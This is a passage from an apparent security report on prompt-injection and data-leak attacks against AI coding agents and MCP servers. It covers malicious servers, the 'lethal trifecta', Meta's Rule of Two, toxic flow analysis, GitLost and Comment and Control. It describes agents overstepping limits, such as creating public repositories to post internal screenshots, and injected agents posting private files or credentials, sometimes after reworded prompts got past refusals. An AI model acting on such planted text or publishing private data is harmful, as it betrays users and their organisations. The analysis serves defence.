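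The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Apiiro uncovered. The attackers published two fake servers on GitHub, supposedly for checking a user's trading volume and points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The user had to download one and connect it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. As soon as the agent started the server on a Windows machine, the server launched a hidden task. In Apiiro's test, the task fetched an encrypted program after about 18 seconds, before the agent had called any tool.

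The malware included one program that steals data and another that watches the clipboard. When the user copies a cryptocurrency address, the second program replaces it with one of 23 built-in addresses, so that a payment goes to the attackers. Those addresses had received about $49,900, but Apiiro could not say how much came from victims and published no victim count.

The attackers focused on getting people to install the servers. One of their repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might make. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 looked like part of a batch of fake accounts.

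The code ran without the model's involvement, so neither a model that perfectly resisted injected instructions nor an approval prompt for a later tool call would have stopped it. Checking the program before running it might have helped, whereas inspecting the code of GitHub's server would not have revealed the issue planted in `pacman`.

Some malicious servers also do the job they advertise. Woollacott reports in *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* on a backdoor in `postmark-mcp`, a package for sending email through an agent. Koi, the security company that reported it to the package registry npm, cited 1,500 compromised installations a week. The model could call the email tool for a legitimate reason, and the server's own code would still steal the email.

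### Bugs in an honest server

Anthropic maintains a reference MCP server for Git, the version-control program. It is separate from GitHub's server and works on repositories stored on disk. Users can start it with a `--repository` setting that is supposed to restrict it to a single repository.

For a time, the setting did not confine the server to the configured repository. The server did not check whether the path in a tool call lay inside that repository, so a call could make it open another one. CIRCL's *GHSA-j22h-9j4x-23w5* (2025) reproduces the advisory that the maintainers published for this flaw, CVE-2025-68145, in December 2025. Version 2025.12.18 added the check.

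Later reports described other gaps in the same boundary. NVD's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) describes an error in the tool that adds files to a pending commit. Before version 2026.1.14, the tool did not check whether the files were inside the repository, so a path containing `../` ("go up one folder") could reach outside it. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) reports another gap, disclosed in an advisory of 28 October 2026. A folder inside the permitted repository could contain a `.git` file that pointed to a different repository, and the server would follow it, allowing tool calls to read and change that repository. Version 2026.10.28 fixed this. The project's example configuration names no version, so users who copied it cannot tell from the configuration whether they have the fix.

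In each case the server failed to enforce a rule, and a programmer could fix the code. The GitHub demonstration involved no such failure.

An attacker can still combine a bug with an injection. The security company Cyata found three flaws in the Git server, including the missing path check. Its researcher Yarden Porat told The Hacker News (*Three Flaws in Anthropic MCP Git Server*, 2026) that an attacker could exploit them through a malicious README, issue or web page. The planted text leads the agent to make a tool call, and the bug lets that call do more than the server should allow. According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, an attacker could delete files, read arbitrary files into the model's context and, in combination with a second server that handles files, run code.

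Cyata noted that the file-reading flaw involved "no direct exfiltration". It could bring a secret file into the conversation, but the agent would still have to send it somewhere. Fixing the bug would block access to that file, but the agent could still follow other planted instructions using its legitimate access.

### Leaks without an attacker

Agents have also published private material when nobody was trying to obtain it. In September 2026 the security company Glow Labs reported more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, from developers at over 300 organisations. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, attributes the leaks to a GitHub restriction that lets people attach images to a pull request only through a browser. Developers had asked their agents to prove that user interface changes worked, but the agents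 were working from the command line, so some put the screenshots in a public repository and linked to them.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in a developer's personal account and uploaded pictures of an internal billing screen showing a utility company's records. The manufacturer's security team missed the upload because the repository was outside its GitHub organisation. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames.

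Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running the Opus 5 model on a test version of Minesweeper. The agent could not attach screenshots from the private repository, so it created a public one to hold them. The test supports this explanation for individual cases, but it does not show that agents chose to publish all 13,000 images. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, a tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At one software vendor, posting screenshots publicly had become standard practice. More than a dozen agents there saved the method for reuse and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings within a week.

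As in the GitHub demonstration, private information ended up on a public page. But a filter that searches tool results for planted instructions would have found none. A rule that stops agents from creating public repositories could have prevented the manufacturer's leak, and would have worked equally well if a stranger had prompted the leak.

### Where the definition is harder to apply

Suppose an attacker takes over a maintainer's GitHub account and adds instructions to an old issue. GitHub now holds text that its apparent author never wrote, but the MCP server still returns it accurately. This is an injection through tool results, because the attacker has no authority over the agent and does not control the server. It would also get past GitHub's Lockdown mode, since the compromised account has push access. If the attacker instead broke into GitHub's hosted MCP server and changed its code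 or tool descriptions, the server would count as malicious, whatever the intentions of the company that runs it.

A malicious server can also hide instructions in its tool results. These reach the agent the same way a stranger's GitHub issue does, but the attacker controls the server and can choose what each user receives. The user can end this attack by removing the server. Removing GitHub's server would also stop a planted issue from reaching the agent, but the user would lose a working tool.

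Shadowing can be confusing because the data leaves through a trusted server. In the WhatsApp experiment with the fact-of-the-day tool, the agent called only the trusted WhatsApp tools, so the malicious server would not have appeared in a log of its calls. The attack is still tool poisoning because the instructions came from a description that the attacker wrote. Classifying attacks by the tool that sends the data out would make the two WhatsApp experiments the same attack, even though uninstalling the malicious server would have stopped only this one.

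Text from a trusted colleague can be the hardest to classify. A colleague with push access might copy a suggested fix from a web forum into an issue without noticing that it includes instructions for an agent. If the agent reads the issue and follows them, this is an injection through tool results. A filter that relies on the issue's author will miss it, because GitHub lists the colleague rather than the stranger who wrote the text. If the colleague instead sends the text in a chat message and the user pastes it into the host, it is still an indirect injection, but the model receives it as part of the user's message rather than through a tool result.

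The colleague might also have written the instructions personally. If the colleague asks for a crash to be fixed, the user who told an agent to work through the issues probably wants that done. But a request to copy the contents of a repository that the colleague isn't allowed to read is an injection, even if the colleague and the user have worked together for years.

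## The three conditions for a leak

The GitHub demonstration needed neither a hostile server nor a software bug. The general argument behind it has four premises.

1. The agent reads untrusted content, which is text that someone other than its user or operator could have written.
2. The agent can read private data.
3. The agent can write to a public sink, which is any action whose output an outsider can observe.
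4. The agent cannot reliably refuse instructions that someone has planted in what it reads.

Therefore, an outsider can make the agent leak private data.

Three weeks after Invariant's disclosure, Willison (2025) gave the first three premises their common name, the "lethal trifecta", in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He treated the fourth as a general property of current language models, so he advised users never to connect tools that together supply the first three.

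He also listed 14 earlier cases in commercial products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. He wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all such flaws, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This removes the third condition without changing the model. A vendor can do this for its own product, but no single vendor controls the system a user builds by connecting tools from several makers to one host.

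The word "reliably" sets a high bar for the model. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Attempts with identical text are not really independent, since a model that refuses once will probably refuse again, but an attacker can vary the wording. A model that refuses 99% of injections may therefore still satisfy the premise.

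The argument also makes two unstated assumptions. The first is that the planted text can influence what happens to the private data, which normally means that both are in the same conversation. The second is that nothing outside the model stops the final call. For example, an agent can meet all four premises without leaking if its user carefully checks every public post.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta turned similar conditions into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a session:

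- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent should not run autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions. The name comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Willison (2025) recounts in *Chromium Docs* that the project has told its programmers since 2019 to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

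Meta's main example is an email assistant, which could follow the rule in three ways. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without the user's real inbox, or send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Each restriction removes one property and makes the assistant less useful in a different way.

Property C is broader than Willison's third condition, because an agent can change state, for example by deleting a file, without sending anything to an outsider. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the broader condition, since the trifecta covers only data theft. But he soon objected on Hacker News, posting as simonw in the thread *New prompt injection papers*, that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent with those two properties can do harm without seeing anything private.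 In March, Willison (2026) linked to an example in which an attacker compromised the production releases of Cline, a coding tool, by prompting an agent that sorted issues.

Meta could answer that a release system is a sensitive system, so an agent that can affect it also has property B. This would preserve the rule, but B would then have to cover anything an attacker might want to change, and few agents with property C would lack B.

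Changes of state can also contribute to leaks by connecting sessions. Suppose an agent with no private access reads a malicious issue on Monday and saves its instructions in a project notes file. On Tuesday, another agent with access to private code reads the file as ordinary documentation and opens a pull request. The first agent had only A and C, and the second appears to have only B and C unless someone remembers where the notes came from. A passage that Willison (2025) posted on 21 October makes a similar point about summaries, which can preserve an injection after the original text is gone.

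Meta allows an agent to switch properties within a session. It may browse the internet first and then gain access to internal systems, provided that it permanently loses the ability to communicate. The reverse order would be unsafe because the internal data would still be in the conversation when the agent started browsing.

### Text that outsiders control

Public issues are untrusted, but an agent restricted to private repositories may also read strangers' text every day. A repository's privacy setting limits who can read it but does not guarantee who wrote its contents. For example, a company might forward customers' emails into private issues. Support tickets can also reach an internal tracker, which is how a later attack through Jira worked.

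A maintainer who reviews an outside contributor's code may barely glance at the commit message, which becomes part of the project's history after the merge. Git also records whatever author name the contributor typed into its settings, so a filter that relies on that name is easy to bypass. For an internal coding agent, Meta suggests filtering every source by the lineage of its authors and having people review anything wrongly blocked.

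Dependency files are written by people even further removed from the project. A small project can install hundreds of packages, each with its own README and comments. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) counts dependency metadata among the inputs an attacker can control, along with issues and READMEs. Zhang and colleagues also include text in a cloned repository or an installed package, even once it is on the user's own disk. That is sensible, since copying a file does not change who wrote it. But getting a project to install a package is harder than opening an issue, so untrusted content varies in how easily an attacker can plant it.

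Tools that write data can also bring in outside text. Zhang and colleagues describe a Slack tool that updates a group's name or handle. Its response may include the group's existing description, which somebody else wrote, so an agent renaming a group could receive an injection.

To find such tools, Zhang and colleagues built MCPSEC, a program that reads only each tool's name, description and input schema. It uses the language model GPT-5.4 to predict where the tool's data comes from. Ordinary code combines these predictions into possible paths from an outside source to the agent's context. GPT-5.4 then rates each path by whether the text would arrive intact, how easily an attacker could write it, whether the output can express instructions, and whether anything sanitises it.

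MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools in the sample, including 94 of the 95 that the researchers confirmed as vulnerable. Its recall was 98.9%, but flagging every tool would have achieved 100%. At least 66% of the flagged tools were vulnerable, and the true share may be higher because some of the 82 unconfirmed tools were unsuitable for testing. A simpler method, in which GPT-5.4 revised its own first answer, flagged 98 tools and found 81 of the 95. MCPSEC found 13 more of the confirmed vulnerable tools but also flagged 45 more tools overall.

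Of the 143 flagged tools, 132 (92.3%) pass on external data unsanitised, and these make up 75% of the full sample. Many tools return only an identifier or a status message, which is too limited to carry instructions. When the researchers ran the flagged tools, roughly three quarters returned outside content in a form that could still carry instructions.

GitHub's server was one of the 20. The researchers sampled at most ten of its 41 tools and published no separate result for it. They name pull request titles and profile biographies as places where an attacker could plant text. The results count data flows, not successful attacks, and they do not show how common the weakness is across MCP, because the 20 servers came from a list of popular ones and all used external data.

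### Data that counts as private

GitHub clearly marks which repositories are private, but some information has no such mark because it is sensitive only in combination.

For example, a file in `client-billing` lists the version of each library that the billing system uses. The version numbers aren't secret, but an attacker who knows which ones the company uses can look up their published flaws and choose one to exploit. Similarly, a single invoice total may be harmless, but all of them together reveal the company's revenue.

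Labeling each item separately would miss both cases. A formal secrecy system can give a combined document the strictest label of its parts, but this helps only if somebody marked at least one part as secret. Treating everything that requires the user's token as private is safer, but the agent then cannot mention a version number in a public bug report without approval, even when the maintainers need that number.

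Tools that were not installed to read private data can also expose it. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the source code of 10,655 MCP servers and found that 1,317 (12.4%) had a path by which credentials or personal information could reach a log, an outgoing request or the text returned to the model. For example, a failed call might return an error message containing the server's access token, which puts the token in the agent's context even though the agent never asked for a secret.

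The share of servers that can give an injected agent something to steal this way may be lower. Some of the 1,317 might only write secrets to a log on the user's computer, which a remote attacker cannot read. Yan and colleagues also count sending secrets to a remote model as a leak. Whether it is one for the user depends on their agreement with the model's provider, but a stranger who posted an issue would still need a sink to receive the secrets.

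The conversation itself may also contain private information. Meta's design for a web research assistant limits the agent's access to private information "beyond the initial prompt". If the user pastes a confidential contract into that prompt and asks for background research, the second condition is met even if no connected tool can access private data.

### Sinks that look like reads

Opening a public pull request publishes its contents. Fetching a web page can also leak data, even though it looks like reading, because the request sends the page's address to the computer that hosts it, and an address can contain data. An attacker with a website can get the agent to request an address on that site that includes a private string, then find the string in the site's log, even if no page exists at that address.

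Loading an image works the same way, and Willison also includes links that the user clicks. A host that asks for approval before "write" tools but not "read" tools would miss all of these except the click.

Meta's hypothetical travel assistant may visit only addresses supplied by trusted sources, not ones it composes itself. The source has to be trusted because an agent can leak data even by choosing from a fixed list of pages if an attacker can see which ones it picks. A choice among N pages carries up to log₂ N bits. With 256 pages, each visit could convey eight bits, enough for one ordinary character, and 16 visits could convey a 128-bit key. The agent would have to follow an elaborate scheme, which makes this much less practical than putting the text in an address.

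Some tools meet several conditions at once. Zhang and colleagues tested a Chrome DevTools server tool that runs JavaScript in the open browser page. They stored dummy login credentials in the browser, put an injection on a demonstration page and asked an agent to summarise the page. In two of three runs, the agent used the tool to run a script that read the credentials and sent them to a remote server. The tool's description included a web request as an example, so a careful reader could have known in advance that the tool could send data out.

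Whether something is a sink also depends on what the attacker can read. Most people cannot see a comment in a private repository, but an attacker who is a collaborator there can. A customer can normally see the support tickets they open, so an agent's reply to a ticket can easily leak data to an attacker who opened it.

### Are the conditions enough?

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when all three conditions are present. The researchers assembled ten chains of popular tools, each with one tool to read outside content, one to read private data and one to send data out. Nine chains combined several servers at random, and the tenth used only a Microsoft 365 server. The researchers planted instructions where the first tool would find them, turned off confirmations in Cursor and made an ordinary request, such as fetching a page. They ran each chain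 ten times.

Nine of the ten chains leaked at least once. The planted text entered the context in every run, but the data got out in only 36 of 100. The most successful chain fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, and it leaked in eight of its ten runs. The one that never leaked had to read work items from the planning service Monday.com and leak them as folder names on Discogs, a site for cataloguing music collections. Zhao and colleagues suggest that attacks work better when the tools belong together. That is plausible, but the ten chains differed in too many other ways to tell.

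They then ran the web, file and email chain with different models in five host applications, using three attack texts and five runs for each combination. Their combined results are as follows.

| Model | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
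| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 of 75 |

The tools were the same throughout, so the first three conditions are not sufficient on their own. The two zeros do not show that GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are safe. The 75 runs used only three attack texts, and even if the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would reach 4.8%. GPT-5 did follow Hu and colleagues' poisoned tool descriptions.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a given model behaves similarly in different hosts. GPT-4.1 is an exception, having leaked in 9 of 15 runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in 3 of 60 in other hosts. The host's standing instructions or its way of presenting tool results may explain the difference, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

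An outsider needs all three conditions to steal data by injection. Without untrusted content, the outsider cannot steer the agent. Without private data, there is nothing to steal, and without a sink, the data never reaches the outsider. An accidental leak, like that of the internal screenshots, can happen without untrusted content.

Because each condition is necessary, completely removing any one of them stops the attack, regardless of the model or how the attacker words the injected prompt. Most measures only partly remove a condition. For example, a token limited to three private repositories instead of thirty still exposes three. The conditions then work more like risk factors, and each additional source, secret or sink gives the attacker another opportunity or more to steal.

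### Toxic flow analysis on five GitHub tools

Invariant Labs (2025) published a method in July 2025 for finding these combinations before an attacker does. According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), the method first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might call its tools, recording how far each tool can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could serve as a sink. It then finds the toxic flows among those sequences and scores each one.

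Neither post gives the scoring formula, but a simple one illustrates the idea. This example uses five tools from GitHub's server and a classic token with access to both `garden-planner` and `client-billing`. Each tool gets a score from 0 to 3 for how freely outsiders can write what it returns, how sensitive that data can be, and how visible its output is to the public.

| Tool | Outsiders' text | Private data | Public output |
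|---|---|---|---|
| `list_issues` | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| `search_repositories` | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| `get_file_contents` | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| `add_issue_comment` | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| `create_pull_request` | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The first three tools each get two labels, because what they return depends on the repository. `list_issues` returns strangers' text from `garden-planner` and confidential discussions from `client-billing`.

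Next, we draw an arrow from one tool to another whenever the first tool's result can influence a call to the second. The host puts every result into the same conversation, so every tool has an arrow to every other tool. Each tool also has an arrow to itself, because the agent can call the same tool on two repositories. This gives 25 arrows.

For a leak to occur, an agent must read untrusted text and private data, in either order, and then write somewhere public. Any of the three reading tools can do either read, and two tools can write. So 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 of the 125 possible sequences of three calls are toxic flows.

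A flow's score is the product of the relevant scores of its three steps. Reading a stranger's issue, then a private file, then opening a pull request scores 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, the maximum. This is essentially the route in Invariant's demonstration. Reading a stranger's repository description in a search result, then getting the names of private repositories from another search, then posting a public comment scores 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. The scores help decide which flow to deal with first, but they do not mean that the first leak is 4.5 times as likely as the second.

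Multiplication also makes the total zero if any one condition is missing. If the developer replaces the classic token with one restricted to `garden-planner`, the private-data score falls to 0 for all five tools, and none of the 18 flows remains.

A scanner can find possible leaks by looking for three calls that fill the three roles. Zhang and colleagues counted 41 tools on GitHub's server, which gives 41³ = 68,921 sequences to check. Invariant argues that securing an agent means considering every possible combination of its tools, and 41 tools have about 2.2 trillion combinations. The scanner doesn't have to examine them all, because adding a tool never removes a flow that was already possible. A longer route, such as one that saves a commit before opening the pull request, still contains the three calls.

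Labeling the tools correctly is harder. If someone labels the Slack group tool as write-only, the analysis will miss any injection that arrives in the tool's response. Labels that assume the worst would trigger a warning for nearly every useful coding agent on GitHub, and users may learn to ignore it. Invariant proposes adding data from running agents. This could distinguish a call that reads `garden-planner` from one that reads `client-billing`, but only once the agent is in use.

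Invariant released the method as a preview in its scanner, MCP-scan, without reporting how many toxic flows it missed or how many warnings were false. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (November 2025), an entry in Thoughtworks' regular guide to new technology, rated the technique "Assess" and described it as still in its early stages. A warning does not block anything, so someone still has to remove a tool, narrow a token's permissions or add a check.

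### Two safe servers, one unsafe agent

The same graph shows why reviewing servers one at a time isn't enough. Suppose one server fetches web pages, which exposes the agent to untrusted content. The addresses it requests can serve as a sink, but it cannot open the user's files. A second server reads those files and has no internet access. If the user wrote all of them, this server brings in private data but no untrusted content. An agent connected to both servers meets all three conditions.

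With U for untrusted content, P for private data and S for a public sink, connecting both servers to one agent gives

{U, S} ∪ {P} = {U, P, S}

A web page can now contain instructions for the agent to open a file and include the contents in the next address it requests. Neither server has changed, but the data passes from one to the other through the model's context. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the similar example of a database query followed by an email, where each tool complies with security policy on its own.

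A reviewer who approves the file server therefore cannot promise that it will stay safe. The user might add the web server six months later, and the reviewer of that server may not know that the user already has the file server.

Zhao and colleagues also surveyed how often servers have these capabilities. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools and used a language model and human reviewers to pick out 5,666 tools that looked risky from their descriptions. They then ran those tools and confirmed that 1,062 were risky, or 8.7% of all the tools collected, on 370 servers. Of the servers, 128 could read outside content, 155 could read private data, 96 could send data out, and only two could do all three.

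There are about 1.9 million ways to get all three capabilities by choosing one server from each group. A user who installed five of the 1,360 servers at random would have roughly a 5% chance of getting all three, and with ten servers the chance would be about 21%. The real chance could be much higher, because people connect email, files and the web to use them together. Those are also the three capabilities in the chain that leaked most often.

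The survey's counts are uncertain. About 30% of the servers required access tokens that the researchers found hard to obtain, and others needed complex supporting software. The result also depends heavily on what counts as risky. Tan and colleagues found security-sensitive capabilities in 886 of 1,127 tools (79%), but they counted declared capabilities, whether or not anyone had managed to run the tools.

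The figure of two servers with all three capabilities is probably too low. Zhao and colleagues labelled 18 tools on the server for Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting service, as reading outside content and none as reading private data. Gitee hosts both public and private repositories, so the same tool may read both, as `get_file_contents` does on GitHub.

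## Later leaks that vary the pattern

In the leak that Invariant Labs staged in May 2025, the account's owner typed a request, and the agent used the owner's token and leaked the data in a pull request. Other cases differ in what starts the agent, whose access it uses, or how the data gets out. Some do not involve MCP.

| Case | What starts the agent | Whose access it uses | How the data leaves |
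|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant's demonstration, May 2025 | The owner's request | The owner's | Public pull request |
| GitLab Duo, May 2025 | A question to the assistant | The person asking | Image request |
| Supabase, mid-2025 | A developer's request | A database key that bypasses row-level restrictions | Reply in the attacker's support ticket |
| Jira and Cursor, August 2025 | A developer's request | The developer's | Web request |
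| CamoLeak, October 2025 | A question to the assistant | The person asking | Series of image requests |
| Comment and Control, April 2026 | An event on GitHub | The workflow's | Comment or commit |
| GitLost, July 2026 | The assignment of an issue | A token stored for the workflow | Public comment |

### GitLost: a leak with no user present

In July 2026, Sasi Levi's *GitLost* described an agent that, while nobody was using it, published a private file. Levi leads research at Noma Security, which sells security products for AI agents and so has the same kind of commercial interest as Invariant.

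The agent ran in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub released as a preview in February 2026. The product builds on GitHub Actions, which runs jobs automatically when something happens in a repository. In an agentic workflow, the developer writes instructions in plain English and a model decides which tools to call, whereas in an ordinary Actions job the developer specifies each command. Settings at the top of the workflow file determine what starts the workflow, what it may read and what it may publish.

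Levi's workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

Noma used its own repositories for this workflow, as Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) explains. Some coverage gave the impression that Noma had come across the workflow at a real company. For example, SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* says that Noma "discovered" how a workflow was configured.

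One of these repositories, `poc`, was public, and another, `testlocal`, was private. The planted issue looked like a sales executive's note after a customer meeting, with a few open questions. One was a request for the private repository's README. The agent fetched the READMEs of both repositories and posted them in a public comment. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the attack also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README.

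MCP Directory's *GitLost*, which reproduces the agent's reply and the workflow's settings, shows that the leaked private README contained only a title and three words describing it as a developer's test. As in Invariant's demonstration, the same access would normally have covered the source code too.

### What the attacker still needed

Levi writes that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait. He also calls the attacker "unauthenticated", but opening an issue requires a GitHub account, though not a role in the target organisation.

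Someone also had to assign the issue, which an outsider normally cannot do. Levi attributes this step to a GitHub automation, whereas MCP Directory says the researchers assigned the issue themselves. Many projects assign new issues automatically, and Levi reports that the attack worked with other triggers too. An attack on a workflow that runs when someone opens an issue would need no help from an insider.

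GitHub also has a default filter that hides outsiders' content from workflows in public repositories. Noma staged the attack in its own repositories, so the demonstration is weak evidence that a stranger's issue would get past that filter.

If it does, the attacker has advantages that Invariant's attacker lacked. The owner of `pacman` had to ask about the issues before the agent would read the planted text, and could have refused a tool call. Levi's workflow started automatically and had no approval step. It also replied in public, so the attacker could see whether the model had refused, then change the wording and open another issue. Repeated attempts would be visible, but a project that has automated its replies may have no one reading them closely.

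### The part played by GitHub's MCP server

The agent read the private repository through GitHub's official MCP server. According to GitHub's documentation, agentic workflows run this server by default, inside the same virtual machine as the job. In the settings that MCP Directory reproduces, the server is version 0.32.0 and is set to read-only mode.

The server was in read-only mode and could not post anything, but the workflow published its comment through a separate component, which GitHub calls safe outputs. This component allowed the agent to add a comment and did not check whether the text came from a private repository. Restricting the server to reading did not prevent the leak, because the agent could still read private data through the server and post it publicly through safe outputs.

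The issue and the README may have reached the model by different routes. A workflow can insert the text of the event that triggered it into the model's instructions, or the agent can fetch the issue through the MCP server. In the first case, GitLost would be an indirect injection that used an MCP server to collect the private data, but not strictly an injection through a tool result. That would help the attacker, because the planted text would bypass any filter on the server's results.

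In March, four months before Levi's post, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warned that an injected agent could hide stolen secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub ran the agent in a container with a firewall that restricted internet access, and kept write access separate. The firewall did not stop Levi's attack, because the data left through a comment that the workflow was supposed to post.

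The model's own resistance also failed. According to Expert Insights, the model refused the planted request when it stood alone but complied after Levi reworded it. Levi describes testing variations repeatedly, so the demonstration shows that an attack is possible but not how often one would work. Expert Insights names the model as GitHub Copilot, but the workflow file specifies Claude Opus 4.6.

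MCP Directory presents the rewording as a way past GitHub's threat detection, a separate check that can run before the workflow publishes anything. Levi's account fits better with the rewording getting past the model's own refusal, because he says the model changed its output where it would otherwise have refused. The demonstration was also a weak test of threat detection. GitHub says the check looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code changes, and a README with a title and three words contains no secret. The check might have done better with a password, but ordinary private source code could look as harmless as the README.

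### A critical flaw or a misconfigured workflow?

Noma called GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub Agentic Workflows. Several developers replied on the demonstration's issue page that Noma had caused the problem by giving the agent too much access. MCP Directory quotes one of them, SkPhilipp, who pointed out that the researchers had created a token with access to private repositories and handed it to an AI. Another, ylemkimon, quoted GitHub's advice to give a workflow access to as few repositories as possible.

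GitHub's documentation supports them on the facts. By default, an agentic workflow can read its own repository and all public ones. It can read other private repositories only if someone creates an additional credential and stores it for the workflow. In an earlier version of GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the answer to whether workflows can read other repositories was "Not by default". Levi could not have carried out the attack on a workflow that had only the default access.

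The extra access can be hard to notice. The settings in Levi's file request read permission for contents, issues and pull requests, which looks cautious, but those permissions apply to the workflow's own repository and do not cover an additional token. If an administrator saves such a token under a special name that GitHub reserves for it, workflows use it even if their files do not mention it. The settings at the top of Levi's file name no token, so Noma may have supplied one this way. The compiled workflow passes a token to the MCP server, but as a variable, so the file does not show which repositories the token covers.

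A separate setting can restrict which repositories the agent may read, but if the author omits it, the agent can read everything the token covers. A developer reviewing the file could approve a workflow that looks confined to one public repository but can read every private repository in the organisation. The administrator would have made the mistake, but GitHub's design makes it easier to miss.

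jakewins, on Hacker News, compared the demonstration to running an ordinary automated job with access to secrets on code submitted by the public. If the secrets leak, he argued, it is the fault of whoever set up the job. The comparison is a good one, but GitHub did not leave that older problem entirely to its users. By default it withholds secrets from jobs that start when an outsider submits a pull request from their own copy of a repository. It could similarly refuse to give an agent a cross-repository token when a stranger's issue starts the workflow, unless an administrator explicitly allows it.

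In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, a report on the disclosure, Levi describes a mismatch between the repositories the agent has permission to read and the places its input comes from. He argues that the problem is the combination, since either would be acceptable alone. As with Invariant's demonstration, advice to narrow the token does not help a team whose agent needs private code to deal with a public bug report.

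MCP Directory adds that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it tests, so the researchers' choice of token does not refute their finding. This is right, but it does not justify the word "critical" either. The severity for GitHub's users depends on how many of them combine a public trigger, private access and public replies. Neither side gave a count, and MCP Directory only guesses that some users do.

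Another Hacker News commenter, sevenzero, proposed treating the agent as working for the person who contacts it and giving it no permissions that person lacks. This would settle more of the dispute than blaming either party. It is close to the remedy for a confused deputy, which was hard to apply to Invariant's demonstration because the owner's request and the stranger's issue both shaped the agent's actions. GitLost is simpler because the issue has a named author and nobody else is giving the agent a task. GitHub could therefore limit the run to what that author may read, which would have kept the agent from reading the private README. The drawback is that the agent could no longer consult private code to answer a stranger's bug report, even when its answer would reveal nothing confidential.

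GitLost also shows why looking for instructions in an issue is not enough. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a Hacker News discussion in which mcv observed that the system is meant to treat users' input as instructions. Levi's workflow was built to answer issues, and a question about a README is an ordinary issue. Answering it was harmless for `poc` but leaked private data for `testlocal`, only because different people were allowed to read each file.

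### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing, and SiliconANGLE reports that GitHub knew Noma was publishing. GitHub did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma had proposed that GitHub add a note about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation, but GitHub had not added it.

The proposed warning about sharing keys would address a configuration mistake, which doesn't fit well with the claim of a critical flaw in the product. Noma argues that code cannot fix the underlying weakness. That is a fair claim about the model, but GitHub could still change which credentials a workflow receives.

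Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, a security vendor's blog post, says that GitHub updated its documentation after the disclosure. GitHub's FAQ does not confirm this. A later version still says that workflows can read other repositories with a suitable token, and its answer does not warn about public issues. It also drops the words "Not by default", although workflows still need a token.

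MCP Directory found no CVE, code fix or public statement from GitHub, and GitHub does not appear to have announced a fix since. An organisation can prevent this particular leak without a fix from GitHub by removing the cross-repository token from any workflow that outsiders can start.

### When the workflow's own credentials leak

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, a related set of attacks on three AI agents that work on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. The attacker put instructions in ordinary GitHub text, such as a pull request title or an issue comment. The agent then leaked credentials from its runtime environment to the attacker through GitHub comments or commits.

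These attacks did not need an MCP server to fetch private files, because the valuable data was already on the machine running the agent. A stolen model provider key lets an attacker run up charges on someone else's account, while a stolen GitHub token may give access to repositories until it expires. In Levi's attack, the token stayed hidden and the attacker received only what the agent fetched. A stolen token can be more damaging because the attacker can use it directly, without going through a model.

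### Images that carry data

GitLab Duo is an AI assistant built into GitLab, a code-hosting service that competes with GitHub. In May 2025, a few days before Invariant's disclosure, the company Legit Security published an attack on Duo. The attacker hid instructions in a project, for example in a comment or the description of a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request). When someone with access to private code asked Duo about that content, Duo also read the hidden instructions.

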